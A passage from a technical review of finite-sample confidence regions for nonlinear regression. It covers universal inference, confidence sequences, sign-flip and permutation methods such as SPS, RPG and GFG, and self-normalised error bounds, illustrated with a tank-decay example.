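By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/α with probability at most α, so the region misses θ* with at most that probability. The proof does not require smoothness, identifiability or a minimum sample size, and a poor θ̂₁ makes the region larger but not invalid.

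With normal errors of known variance, taking logarithms turns the condition into

S₀(θ) − S₀(θ̂₁) ≤ 2σ² ln(1/α),

where S₀ is the sum of squares on the held-out data. At 95% the right side is 5.99σ², whatever the number of parameters. A badly fitting stationary point gets no special treatment here, because the region compares whole sums of squares.

The same region is valid for many errors that are not normal. Suppose only that they are independent and sub-Gaussian with a known bound σ, meaning that E exp(λε_i) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Let D_i be the difference between the predictions f(x_i, θ̂₁) and f(x_i, θ*). Expanding the squares gives

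[S₀(θ*) − S₀(θ̂₁)]/(2σ²) = Σ [ε_i D_i/σ² − D_i²/(2σ²)].

Setting λ = D_i/σ² in the sub-Gaussian bound shows that the exponential of the right side has mean at most 1, and Markov's inequality completes the proof as before. Mean-zero errors of absolute value at most 0.1 satisfy the bound with σ = 0.1, whatever their distribution, so a specification sheet may provide all the noise information this region needs. The model must still be correct for some θ, as *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses.

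If σ is unknown but the errors are exactly normal, the analyst can maximise L₀ over σ separately for each θ. With n₀ held-out measurements and estimates θ̂₁ and σ̂₁ from the other part, the region contains every θ with

S₀(θ) ≤ n₀ σ̂₁² exp[(2/n₀) ln(1/α) + S₀(θ̂₁)/(n₀ σ̂₁²) − 1].

If n₀ is 20 and σ̂₁ matches the held-out scatter, the limit is 1.35 times S₀(θ̂₁). Wasserman and colleagues treat other nuisance parameters the same way. They note that an upper bound on the maximum likelihood is enough when the exact maximum is hard to compute.

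### The loss of precision and how to reduce it

Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing*, measured the cost for the mean of p-dimensional normal data, where the classical region is exact and serves as a benchmark. With an even split, the expected squared radius of the universal region, relative to that of the classical one, is

(4 ln(1/α) + 4p)/c,

where c is the chi-square threshold for p parameters. The ratio tends to 4 as p grows and to 2 as α shrinks.

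Averaging the likelihood ratio over many random splits reduces the loss. The average also has mean at most 1 at θ*, so the same threshold applies. At the 95% level, their formulas give these radii as multiples of the classical one:

| Parameters | One split | Many splits (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 1.17 |

With ten parameters, even the averaged region has about five times the volume of the classical region, and the single-split region has about 180 times. *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024), a guide for physicists, also recommends averaging because it removes most of the randomness introduced by the split, though it requires many more likelihood calculations.

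An even split is not always best. For a single parameter at the 95% level, Dunn and colleagues' formula gives a held-out share of 73%, which approaches half as the number of parameters grows. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio for the split likelihood ratio test*, instead chose the split that maximises the test's power. According to Dunn and colleagues, this split holds out less than half the data when the hypothesis fixes most of the parameters, and about half when there are many parameters and the hypothesis leaves most of them free.

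The choice of estimate can matter even more. *Universal Inference for model selection on networks* (2026) examines a success probability estimated by maximum likelihood. If the fitting half contains no successes, the estimate is zero, and a single success in the held-out half then gives that half zero likelihood under the estimate. The ratio is zero for every candidate, so the region excludes none of them. With 50 trials and a true probability of 0.02, this happens in 24% of data sets. Keeping the estimate away from 0 and 1 avoids the problem.

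*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) uses a random threshold, U/α instead of 1/α, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Given a ratio T, the probability that U is below αT is at most αT, which averages at most α, so the region is still valid. In the normal case this lowers the 5.99σ² threshold by 2σ² on average. The analyst must draw U only once, because redrawing it until the verifier issues a certificate would void the guarantee. Data splits and simulated data sets must also be drawn only once, for the same reason.

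Much of the lost precision comes from coverage above the nominal level. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* shows that, in regular, correctly specified models, a nominal 95% region has coverage of about 99.3% or more in large samples. The paper corrects this by subtracting an estimate of the log-ratio's mean and dividing by an estimate of its standard deviation. Coverage then tends to 95% under further conditions, but the region loses its finite-sample guarantee.

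For a regression with known normal noise, neither quantity has to be estimated. Let D(θ) be the vector of differences f(x_i, θ̂₁) − f(x_i, θ) on the held-out data and r₀(θ) the held-out residuals, and define

g(θ) = D(θ)·r₀(θ) / (σ‖D(θ)‖).

g(θ*) is a weighted sum of normal errors, and this sum has mean 0 and variance 1. Keeping every θ with g(θ) ≤ 1.645 therefore gives exactly 95% coverage at every sample size, unless θ̂₁ and θ* give identical predictions. In that case, the region always includes θ*. For a single mean and an even split, the interval is typically 19% longer than the classical one, instead of about twice as long.

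The cutoff for sub-Gaussian errors is √(2 ln 20) = 2.45. The resulting region never extends beyond the universal region from the same split, because the universal condition is equivalent to

g(θ) ≤ σ ln(20)/‖D(θ)‖ + ‖D(θ)‖/(2σ),

and the right side is never below 2.45. Wasserman and colleagues call their own argument a "poor man's Chernoff bound" because it fixes an exponent that a full Chernoff bound would optimise. In this regression the optimisation has a simple solution.

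### Confidence sequences

Sometimes the number of measurements is not known in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of regions C₁, C₂, … that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain θ*, so the guarantee holds no matter when the experiment stops. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) traces the standard method for constructing these sequences back at least to Robbins and Siegmund in 1970.

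Before each measurement y_s, compute an estimate θ̂_{s−1} from the earlier ones, starting with a guess θ̂₀. After t measurements with normal or sub-Gaussian errors, keep every θ with

Σ (y_s − f(x_s, θ))² ≤ Σ (y_s − f(x_s, θ̂_{s−1}))² + 2σ² ln(1/α),

where both sums run from s = 1 to t. Every measurement first tests a prediction and then improves the next one, so no data have to be set aside.

The proof extends the argument for a single split. At θ*, the running product of the likelihood ratios starts at 1, and each new factor has conditional mean at most 1. The product therefore behaves like a gambler's fortune in a game that is fair or unfavorable. If the gambler quits on first exceeding 1/α, the expected fortune on quitting is still at most 1, so the probability of ever exceeding 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). Wasserman and colleagues point out that the intersection of all the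 regions so far is also valid, so the region never has to grow.

Poor early predictions permanently enlarge the region. For a single mean with a good initial guess, the interval is typically about 1.8 times as long as the classical interval for a fixed sample size after 100 measurements, and 2.1 times as long after 10,000. Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, study how to choose the estimates to keep the region small.

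In *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) allow each measurement point x_s to depend on all earlier results, so an engineer can choose the next measurement time after seeing the data. They also replace the single prediction with an average over a prior distribution. The region then contains every θ whose posterior density is at least α times its prior density. A 95% region therefore excludes a parameter value if the data reduce its density by a factor of more than 20.

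This region contains θ* at least 95% of the time whatever the value of θ*, whereas an ordinary Bayesian region guarantees this only on average over the prior. The analyst must choose the prior before seeing the data, and a prior concentrated far from θ* makes the region larger. When the posterior is too hard to compute, the analyst can use a lower bound on the average likelihood, which standard approximation software provides, and the guarantee still holds.

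The table compares the methods on the four measurements after two hours, assuming that σ = 0.1 and that both halves of the data have a mean of 0.05. The prior is uniform over concentrations from 0 to 1.

| Region | 95% range for θ | Errors | Valid whenever sampling stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman–Cousins | 0.96 to ∞ | normal | no |
| Split with g(θ) ≤ 1.645 | 0.90 to ∞ | normal | no |
| Average over a prior | 0.78 to ∞ | sub-Gaussian | yes |
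| Universal, one split | 0.75 to ∞ | sub-Gaussian | no |

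## Which regions are exact when only a symmetry of the noise is known?

The regions in the last section require knowing the distribution of the errors, or at least a bound on it. An engineer often knows neither, but has good reason to think that an error of +0.05 is as likely as one of −0.05. If the errors are also independent, this symmetry is enough for exact coverage at every sample size.

### Flipping the signs of the residuals

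The residuals at θ* are the measurement errors. If the errors are independent and each is symmetric about zero, reversing the signs of some of them gives an equally likely set of errors. At a wrong θ, the residuals also contain a systematic misfit, and random sign flips disrupt its pattern. The analyst can therefore test a candidate θ by comparing its residuals with sign-flipped copies.

Choose a statistic T that is large when the residuals suggest a poor fit, and whole numbers m > q > 0. Draw m − 1 vectors of random signs, each sign being +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each candidate θ, compute T from the real residuals and from the m − 1 flipped versions. Reject θ if the real value is among the q largest of the m values, with a random order drawn in advance to settle ties. The region of accepted candidates has coverage of exactly 1 − q/m:

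1. At θ*, split each error into a magnitude and a sign. By symmetry, the signs are independent fair coin tosses, whatever the magnitudes are.
2. Hold the magnitudes fixed. Multiplying a random sign by another independent random sign gives a third one that is independent of the first. The real sign vector and the m − 1 flipped ones are therefore m independent draws from the same distribution.
3. The same function T turns each of these vectors into a number, so the real value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m.
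4. The real value is among the q largest with probability q/m. This is true for any magnitudes, so it is true overall.

With m = 20 and q = 1, the analyst draws 19 sign vectors and rejects a candidate only if the real data give the largest of the 20 values, so the coverage is 95%. The counting is the same as for the simulation tests in the previous section, but the 19 comparison data sets come from the measured residuals instead of a known noise distribution. The noise level can be unknown and can change between measurements, and the variance can be infinite.

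The same argument works for other symmetries. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the analyst can permute the residuals instead of flipping their signs. Independent errors with a common distribution are exchangeable. Csáji notes in *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Regularized Linear Regression Estimates* that any known group of transformations works if it leaves the joint distribution of the noise unchanged. Switching from sign flips to permutations allows skewed errors but rules out a changing noise level.

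In the tank example, the starting concentration is 1 and the measurements after one, two, three and four hours are 0.60, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.15. Let T be the size of the gradient of the sum of squares, |Σ x_i exp(−θx_i) r_i(θ)|, where r_i(θ) are the residuals. With only four measurements, the analyst can use all 16 sign patterns instead of drawing them at random. The weights x_i exp(−θx_i) are positive, so T is largest among these patterns when all four residuals have the same sign, and the test then rejects θ.

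Individually, the four measurements imply removal rates of 0.51, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.47. All the residuals are positive above 0.52 and negative below 0.47, so the region is the interval from 0.47 to 0.52. It misses θ* only if all four errors have the same sign, which has probability 2/16, so its coverage is 87.5%. HulC would give the same interval with each measurement as its own batch.

Zinovev (2026), in *Confidence regions for a mean from sign-flipped residuals*, proves a limit on confidence intervals for the mean of n measurements with symmetric errors. If the permitted error rate is below 2^(1−n), no valid interval can both have finite ends and shift with the data when a constant is added to every measurement. A 95% interval with both properties therefore needs at least six measurements.

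Drawing the sign vectors at random does not remove the limit. With four measurements and 19 random sign vectors, there is a 92% chance that at least one vector flips all the signs or none. T for that vector ties with the real value at every θ, and the tie-breaking order alone decides whether the region includes the rates above 0.52.

For the region to be exact, the residuals must be computed separately for each candidate parameter value. A shortcut related to the wild bootstrap instead flips the signs of the best fit's residuals once and uses the resulting threshold for every candidate. Zinovev calculated that, for the mean of normal data, a nominal 95% interval built this way missed the true mean 10.4% of the time with 10 measurements, 8.1% with 16 and 6.6% with 30.

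### From LSCR to data-perturbation methods

Engineers who estimate models of dynamical systems from data have developed most of these methods. In 2005 Campi and Weyer introduced leave-out sign-dominant correlation regions (LSCR) for linear systems, building on work by Hartigan from 1969 and 1970. For each candidate θ, LSCR reconstructs the noise sequence that would have produced the data. At θ* the reconstructed sequence is the real noise, whose successive terms are independent, so products of neighbouring terms should average about zero. LSCR averages these products over many subsets of the data and rejects θ if nearly all the averages have the same sign.

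Dalai, Weyer and Campi (2007), in *Parameter identification for nonlinear systems*, extended the method to nonlinear systems whose noise can be recovered by inverting the model. They use a collection of M subsets that includes the empty set and is closed under symmetric difference. The region keeps every θ for which at least q averages are positive and at least q are negative, and its coverage is exactly 1 − 2q/M. With M = 256 and q = 12, the coverage is 90.6%.

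Exact coverage did not make the region useful in their first example,

y_t = θ(y²_{t−1} − 1) + w_t,

with a true θ of zero and standard normal noise w_t. The products of neighbouring noise terms average zero at every θ, not only at the true one, so the region does not shrink as data accumulate. When Dalai and colleagues squared the first term of each product, 1,000 data points gave an interval from −0.05 to 0.03. They offer no general rule for choosing the product.

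A single product rarely determines several parameters, so the user intersects the regions from h different products. The intersection has coverage of at least 1 − 2hq/M, but its exact coverage is no longer known. LSCR regions are also not guaranteed to contain the least-squares estimate.

Csáji, Campi and Weyer (2015), in *Sign-Perturbed Sums*, removed both limitations for linear regression. Their method, SPS, flips signs in the gradient of the sum of squares, which has one component for each parameter. For the model y_t = φ_tᵀθ + ε_t with known regressors φ_t, the statistic is the squared length of

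R^(−1/2) (1/n) Σ φ_t (y_t − φ_tᵀθ),

where R is the average of φ_tφ_tᵀ. Because this is a single number however many parameters there are, the rank argument gives exact joint coverage. The gradient is zero at the least-squares estimate, so the region contains the estimate, except in the very unlikely event that ties leave the region empty. The region also contains the straight line from the estimate to each of its other points, so it cannot have separate pieces.

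*Perturbed Datasets Methods for Hypothesis Testing and Structure of Corresponding Confidence Sets* (Kolumbán, Vajk and Schoukens, 2015) generalizes SPS to a method now called data perturbation. It applies to any model Y = f(θ, X, N) in which the parameter θ, the inputs X and the outputs Y uniquely determine the noise N. For a candidate θ, the analyst recovers the noise, transforms it, generates new outputs from the transformed noise and ranks the real data among the generated data sets.

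Coverage is exact for any statistic, but some statistics are useless, such as the sum of squared residuals at θ, which doesn't change under sign flips or permutations. Whether the region contains the least-squares estimate also depends on the statistic.

The experiment can make a transformation useless too. If all the tank measurements are taken at the two-hour mark, permuting the residuals does not change the gradient, and every comparison is a tie. With random tie-breaking, a nominal 95% region is the whole parameter space 95% of the time and empty 5% of the time. Its coverage is exact, but it carries no information, and with an empty region the verifier would certify anything. Keeping every tied candidate is safer and can only raise the coverage.

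For linear regression, Kolumbán and colleagues proved that the permutation region is connected and contains the least-squares estimate. They also found that SPS can give disconnected regions for dynamical systems. In a simulated system with two parameters and seven data points, the 50% region had one piece around the estimate and another around an inflection point of the sum of squares, where the models were very different from the true one. They suggest keeping only the piece around the estimate if a connected region is needed, since the loss of coverage is usually negligible. But they give no bound on that loss, so a certificate based on that piece alone has no guarantee.

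### Residual-Perturbed Gradient and Global-Fit-Gap

Szentpéteri, Kovács and Csáji (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models*, apply data perturbation to models that are linear in some of their parameters. The prediction is a weighted sum of curves, Σ γ_i φ_i(β, x), where the weights γ and the parameters β inside the curves are unknown. The tank model θ₁ exp(−θ₂x) has this form, with γ = θ₁ and β = θ₂.

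Both of their methods start by choosing m and q and drawing m − 1 random sign flips or permutations, which stay the same for all candidates. The first method, Residual-Perturbed Gradient (RPG), then tests a candidate θ = (β, γ) as follows:

1. Compute the residual vector r and the Jacobian J of the model at θ.
2. Compute the gradient vector Jᵀr/n, and do the same with each transformed residual vector in place of r.
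3. Measure the squared length of each gradient vector S as SᵀR⁻¹S, where R = JᵀJ/n.
4. Reject θ if the real gradient is among the q longest of the m.

The squared length in step 3 equals the squared length of the residuals' projection onto the tangent plane, divided by n. The squared length of this projection is the numerator in the tangent-plane version of Hartley's ratio. Flips and permutations do not change the length of the whole residual vector, so ranking by the projection's length is the same as ranking by Hartley's ratio. RPG is therefore Hartley's test with a ranking in place of the F quantile, so it does not need normal errors. Like Hartley's test, it has the weakness of accepting every stationary point of the sum of squares.

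The second method, Global-Fit-Gap (GFG), avoids this by refitting the model:

1. Compute the residual vector r at θ.
2. Add each transformed residual vector to the predictions at θ, which gives m − 1 artificial data sets.
3. Fit the model to the real data and to each artificial data set by least squares.
4. For each data set, compute how far the sum of squares falls between θ and the best fit.
5. Reject θ if the fall for the real data is among the q largest of the m.

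For the real data, the fall is S(θ) − S(θ̂), which is σ² times the likelihood-ratio statistic for normal errors with known variance. GFG thus gives a likelihood-ratio region, but it computes a separate threshold for each candidate from the data instead of using the chi-square distribution. The least-squares estimate is in the region because the fall there is zero, provided that the program has found the global minimum. A poor local minimum is tested like any other candidate.

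Szentpéteri and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting γ sin(βx)/(βx) to 72 simulated points with normal noise. At the 50% level, both regions contained the true parameter and the best fit, but the RPG region also had a separate part around other stationary points. This extra part can prevent a true safety claim from being certified, though it cannot cause a false claim to be certified.

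They tested coverage on a system with an unknown decay rate and two unknown weights, using permutations and 250 data points. The noise followed a Pareto distribution with infinite variance, so even the asymptotic argument for the ellipsoid fails. Each figure comes from 10,000 simulated data sets with q = 1:

| m | Nominal level | RPG coverage | GFG coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
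| 5 | 80% | 79.9% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 95% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 98% | 97.9% | 98.2% |

All the deviations are within simulation error. Since the theorem already guarantees these levels, the experiment mainly checks the software.

GFG's disadvantage is that it needs many fits, about 190,000 with m = 20 and 2 million with m = 200 on a 100 × 100 grid of candidates. These fits don't have to be repeated for different noise levels. An engineer can reduce the work by running RPG at the 97.5% level first and then running GFG, at the same level, only on the candidates that RPG accepts. Each method misses θ* with probability 2.5%, so the candidates that pass both tests form a region with at least 95% coverage.

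### Models with no linear part

The proof of exact coverage does not use the linear weights. At θ*, the real and transformed data sets differ only in their noise, and the same function ranks them all. RPG works for any model with a computable Jacobian, and GFG works for any model that a program can fit. That includes differential-equation models with independent, symmetric measurement errors. The linear weights only make fitting easier, because a program can solve for γ directly and search only over β.

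The rank argument also works for multiplicative noise. If each measurement is the true concentration multiplied by a random factor, the residuals are the logarithms of the data minus those of the predictions, and the logarithm of the factor must be distributed symmetrically about zero.

Like the simulation tests, GFG keeps its coverage even if the program misses the global minimum, provided the program processes all m data sets the same way. If the analyst uses more starting points for the real data than for the artificial data sets, the region excludes θ* too often.

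Analysts often penalise large parameter values when the data determine some parameters poorly. Csáji builds exact regions for three penalised methods in linear regression (ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net) by transforming the residuals in the gradient and leaving the penalty term unchanged. If the analyst fixes the penalty in advance, a bad choice affects the region's size but not its coverage.

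Claims about boundedness do not extend as easily. Szentpéteri and colleagues state that, under suitable conditions on the transformations, the regions are bounded if the columns of the Jacobian are linearly independent at every parameter value. But no model of their type can meet this condition when all the weights γ are zero, because β then has no effect on the predictions. In the tank model this happens at θ₁ = 0, and by Dufour's theorem a valid region for an unrestricted θ₂ must sometimes be unbounded. Coverage is unaffected, because the rank argument does not require linear independence away from θ*, and at θ* a generalised inverse can replace R⁻¹ if R is singular.

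### How large the regions are

For linear regression, not knowing the noise distribution makes the confidence region only a little larger. Csáji and colleagues compared SPS with the exact F-based ellipsoid on a two-parameter model with normal noise, for which the ellipsoid is designed. The average area of the 95% SPS region was 20% larger than the ellipsoid's with 25 data points and 6% larger with 200.

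The choice of m matters more. All pairs with q/m = 0.05 give 95% coverage, but with few sign vectors the region depends heavily on the random draw and is larger on average. With 25 data points and heavy-tailed noise, the average area was 0.104 for m = 20, 0.081 for m = 100 and 0.079 for m = 200, and it barely decreased for larger m.

For a mean, Zinovev compared a valid interval that encloses the exact region with the invalid shortcut based on the best fit's residuals. In large samples, the valid interval is wider by a fraction of about 0.80/√n, which is 8% with 100 measurements.

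Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024), in *Sample Complexity of the Sign-Perturbed Sums Method*, proved how fast SPS regions shrink in linear regression. With probability at least 1 − δ, the diameter is at most a constant divided by √n for large enough n, which is the same rate as for the classical ellipsoid. In the most favourable case, where no small group of measurements dominates the experiment, the bound has the form

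4f / √(λ₀(n − g)), with g = 2κd² ln(4d(m − q)/δ).

Here d is the number of parameters, λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of R, f grows in proportion to the noise level, and κ ≥ 1 measures how unevenly the information is spread over the measurements. The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian noise and sufficiently varied regressors, but coverage holds without these assumptions.

The bound applies only when n exceeds g. With ten parameters, m = 20, q = 1, δ = 0.1 and the best possible κ, g is about 1,790, so the theorem does not cover smaller experiments. In simulations with two parameters, the actual regions shrank at the predicted rate but were much smaller than the bound.

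Szentpéteri and colleagues prove coverage for RPG and GFG, but no rate. Their plots suggest that GFG regions are often tighter than RPG regions. When they fitted three bell-shaped curves to 35 points, the curves GFG accepted stayed closer to the best fit in places than those RPG accepted.

### Dependent errors, skewed errors and feedback

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a physical experiment. If a badly calibrated sensor adds the same large error to all four tank measurements, every residual at θ* has the same sign, and the interval from the four-measurement example excludes θ* every time.

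Weaker dependence also reduces coverage. Csáji and colleagues simulated 200 data points in which each error carried over 30% of the previous one. The coverage of a nominal 95% region fell to 88.8% for SPS and 88.3% for the asymptotic ellipsoid. Using one random sign for each block of ten consecutive residuals raised SPS's coverage to 94.4%. This remedy is only approximate for dependent errors, but it keeps coverage exact if the errors are independent. In the independent case, it increased the region's average area by 9%.

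A region can be exact under some kinds of dependence between noise terms. *Signed-Perturbed Sums Estimation of ARX Systems* (Carè, Weyer and colleagues, 2024) requires only that flipping the signs of any set of noise terms leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The magnitudes can depend on each other, so noise that comes in bursts is allowed if its signs are still independent coin tosses.

Sign flips are not valid for skewed errors, even if the errors have mean zero. Suppose the four tank errors follow an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero. Each error is positive with probability 37%, and all four have the same sign 17.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for symmetric errors, so the coverage of the interval falls from 87.5% to 82.2%. Permutations restore exact coverage if the errors all have the same distribution and the measurements are taken under different conditions.

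Feedback is a problem when the model predicts each value from earlier measurements. Suppose random inflows disturb the tank, so each hour's concentration is a fixed fraction of the previous hour's plus a random amount. Reversing the sign of the first disturbance would have changed all the later concentrations. Plain SPS flips the disturbance's sign but keeps the recorded concentrations as regressors, so the real and flipped data sets no longer have the same distribution.

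Carè and colleagues solve this by regenerating the outputs. For each candidate, they recover the disturbances, flip their signs and run the model forward again, so that every flipped data set has its own regressors. Coverage is again exact, and the region still contains the least-squares estimate, except in the very unlikely event of a tie. With 40 data points and two parameters, the 95% region was similar in size to the asymptotic ellipsoid.

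Their theorem assumes that the system's inputs do not depend on its outputs. Csáji mentions extensions to systems under feedback control and to GARCH models, in which the noise level depends on past values. The assumption also fails when a technician picks the next measurement time after seeing the last result. Flipping an earlier error could have changed that time, so the comparison data sets must also follow the technician's rule. If nobody has written the rule down, the rank argument does not apply, but the confidence sequences based on likelihood mixing remain valid under their own noise assumptions.

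## Do finite-sample error bounds for nonlinear least squares yield usable regions?

Most of the finite-sample regions so far test every candidate θ separately. Learning theorists usually start from the least-squares estimate θ̂ instead and prove a bound on its distance from θ*. If an engineer can compute the bound, the ball or ellipsoid of that size around θ̂ is a valid region. But theorems that carry the name "finite-sample" leave different things open:

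- Some prove only a rate, such as an error of at most C√(p/n) for p parameters, with no value for C.
- Some give every constant, but in terms of the unknown θ*, such as the slope of the model there.
- Some involve only the data and quantities the engineer already knows, such as a noise bound from a specification sheet. Only these theorems yield a region.

### The self-normalised ellipsoid

Computable bounds exist for linear models. Let y_t = φ_tᵀθ* + ε_t with known regressors φ_t, and let θ̂ minimise the sum of squares plus a penalty (θ − μ)ᵀP(θ − μ), where μ is an initial guess and P a matrix that the engineer chooses. Write V for the sum of the matrices φ_tφ_tᵀ and ‖u‖_A for √(uᵀAu). In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

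‖θ* − θ̂‖_{P+V} ≤ c + σ√(ln det(I + P⁻¹V) + 2 ln(1/δ))

after every measurement simultaneously. Here c is a known upper bound on ‖θ* − μ‖_P. Given everything observed earlier, each error must have mean zero and be sub-Gaussian with a known σ. The regressors may depend on earlier results, so the bound covers feedback control.

The noise affects the estimate only through the sum s = Σ φ_tε_t. The proof shows that

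exp(‖s‖²_{(P+V)⁻¹}/(2σ²)) / √det(P + V)

never rises on average from one measurement to the next, so Ville's inequality limits how large it can ever become. The bound is called self-normalised because V, which can itself be random, sets the scale for s.

Simpson, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification*, extend the method to several outputs at once and tighten the treatment of the penalty. Their radius is

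√(c² + σ² ln det(I + P⁻¹V) + 2σ² ln(1/δ)),

which is never larger than the 2011 radius and can be smaller by a factor of up to √2.

In an example with two parameters, σ = 1, P = I and 100 measurements with V = 100I, both radii without the c term are √(2 ln 101 + 2 ln 20) ≈ 3.90 at the 95% level. The usual ellipsoid, which is exact for a linear model with fixed regressors and normal errors of known variance, has radius √5.99 ≈ 2.45, so the self-normalised ellipsoid is about 1.6 times as wide. With c = 2, the 2011 radius rises to 5.90 and the new one to 4.38.

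If the engineer fixes the regressors in advance and needs only the final estimate, a simpler bound holds for ordinary least squares. For any number h > 0 chosen beforehand,

‖θ* − θ̂‖_V ≤ σ√((1 + h)(p ln(1 + 1/h) + 2 ln(1/δ))).

Simpson and colleagues state the case h = 1, but other values of h follow from the same lemma and can do better:

| Radius in units of σ | 2 parameters, 95% | 10 parameters, 95% | 2 parameters, 99.9% |
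|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ellipsoid | 2.45 | 4.28 | 3.72 |
| Self-normalised, V = 100P, no c term | 3.90 | 7.22 | 4.80 |
| Fixed regressors, h = 1 | 3.84 | 5.08 | 5.51 |
| Fixed regressors, best h | 3.39 | 5.03 | 4.52 |

These regions are usable. At 99.9% confidence and with two parameters, the best fixed-regressor ellipsoid is only 22% wider than the exact one, and it holds for any sub-Gaussian noise. The self-normalised radius grows with the amount of data because it has to hold at every time, but the growth is slow. For two parameters, it reaches 4.94 at 10,000 measurements.

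In 10,000 simulated runs of a cubic regression with feedback and 20 measurements, both the old and the new bound failed less often than δ. However, Simpson and colleagues set c to its true value, which an engineer would not know. A small change removes the need for it. Their inequality also holds with the actual distance ‖θ* − μ‖_P in place of c, so the engineer can keep every θ with

‖θ − θ̂‖²_{P+V} ≤ ‖θ − μ‖²_P + σ² ln det(I + P⁻¹V) + 2σ² ln(1/δ).

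If V is invertible, this region is an ellipsoid around the ordinary least-squares estimate. In the two-parameter example, its radius is 4.38 if that estimate lies at distance 2 from μ.

The region is also a special case of the one that Kirschner and colleagues obtain by averaging the likelihood over a prior. In this case, the prior is normal with mean μ and covariance σ²P⁻¹. Their method extends the self-normalised ellipsoid to nonlinear models without curvature constants. For these models, the region may not be an ellipsoid, and averaging over the prior takes more computation.

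### Nonlinear models with linear parameters

Some nonlinear systems need no extension because the unknown constants enter the equations linearly. In one of Simpson and colleagues' examples, five temperatures evolve according to two unknown heat-transfer coefficients, with noise uniform between −1 and 1. The 2011 bound for a single output does not apply directly because each coefficient affects all five temperatures. The new bound on the two coefficients gave limits on the one-step prediction error about a hundred times smaller than those from ignoring the physics and estimating all 35 entries of a general linear model, mainly because there were far fewer unknowns.

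The tank with random inflows also fits this pattern. Its model is linear in a = exp(−θ₂), the fraction of the concentration that remains after an hour, and an interval for a converts exactly into an interval for the removal rate θ₂. But the technician has to measure the concentration without error, because a measurement error would also enter the next hour's regressor.

### From a convex set to a curved surface

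Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl (2026), in *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty*, prove the refined bound for a fit restricted to a known convex set that contains θ*, such as concentrations between 0 and 1. Their argument shows why nonlinear least squares is harder. At the best fit within a convex set, a small step towards θ* cannot reduce the objective. Leaving out the penalty, let d be the difference between the fitted and the true predictions and ε the vector of errors. The argument then gives

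‖d‖² ≤ ε·d.

A nonlinear model restricts the predictions to a curved surface, which is not convex, and the straight step towards the true predictions may leave it. All that remains is that θ̂ fits the data at least as well as θ*, which gives the weaker inequality

‖d‖² ≤ 2ε·d.

The direction of d depends on the noise, so a bound has to cover every direction that the fit might take. Suppose θ* is one of K candidates on a grid. For each candidate, the component of the noise along the line from the true predictions to that candidate's predictions exceeds σ√(2 ln(K/δ)) with probability at most δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

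‖f(θ̂) − f(θ*)‖ ≤ 2σ√(2 ln(K/δ)),

where f(θ) is the vector of predictions and θ̂ is the best fit on the grid. This bound is computable, and it holds at every sample size for any nonlinear model with fixed measurement points. For a 100 × 100 grid at the 95% level, the right side is 9.9σ, four times the radius of the usual ellipsoid, compared with 1.8 times for a universal region from a single split. If θ* lies between grid points, the engineer also has to allow for the gap.

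A more general version of the bound depends on how many small balls are needed to cover all the functions the model can produce. In their 2025 preprint, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori describe this covering approach as conservative. It has been useful for models with few parameters, but its estimates are vacuous for models with more parameters than data. According to *Pointwise Confidence Estimation in the Non-linear ℓ²-regularized Least Squares* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2026), a non-asymptotic bound can instead use the model's local sensitivity to its parameters.

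### Spokoiny's expansions

A bound on predictions can leave the parameters unbounded. The impossibility proof for the decay example showed that no valid region for an unrestricted removal rate can always be finite. A theorem that puts a finite ellipsoid around θ̂ therefore needs a further assumption, such as a limited parameter range or a minimum sample size that depends on θ*.

Spokoiny (2023), in *Estimation and inference for Deep Neuronal Networks*, makes these assumptions explicit. The main results are finite-sample versions of the two approximations behind the usual regions:

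- The Fisher expansion says that θ̂ − θ* equals the weighted sum of errors from the linear approximation, plus a remainder of order p/√N when measured in standard errors.
- The Wilks expansion says that the log-likelihood ratio equals its quadratic approximation plus a remainder of order p^(3/2)/√N.

Here p is the effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters when the fit includes a penalty. N is an effective sample size, which is large when the model's higher derivatives are small relative to its first derivatives. If the effective dimension doubles, the effective sample size must increase eightfold to keep the Wilks remainder constant.

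The nonlinear proof treats the predictions as extra unknowns η and adds a penalty for any mismatch between η and the model. The measurements then interact only with η, so the random part of the objective is linear in the unknowns. This device does not change the least-squares estimate. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The user has a starting guess θ₀, and θ* lies in a known ellipsoid around it.
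- Within that ellipsoid, the matrix XᵀX, where X is the Jacobian, changes by at most a third in any direction.
- N bounds the second and third derivatives throughout the ellipsoid.
- The errors have a known tail bound, such as a sub-Gaussian one.

The user may first compress the n measurements into q numbers. For noise with standard deviation 1, the theorem then requires at least

N > 144(√q + √(2x))²,

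where the probability of failure is 3e⁻ˣ. With q = 2 and 95% confidence, N must exceed about 2,600. If the compression projects the data onto the tangent plane, this limits the parameter-effects curvature at θ₀ to about 0.014, some forty times below the Bates–Watts cutoff. Ordinary least squares on 100 uncompressed measurements has q = 100, which raises the minimum N to about 23,800.

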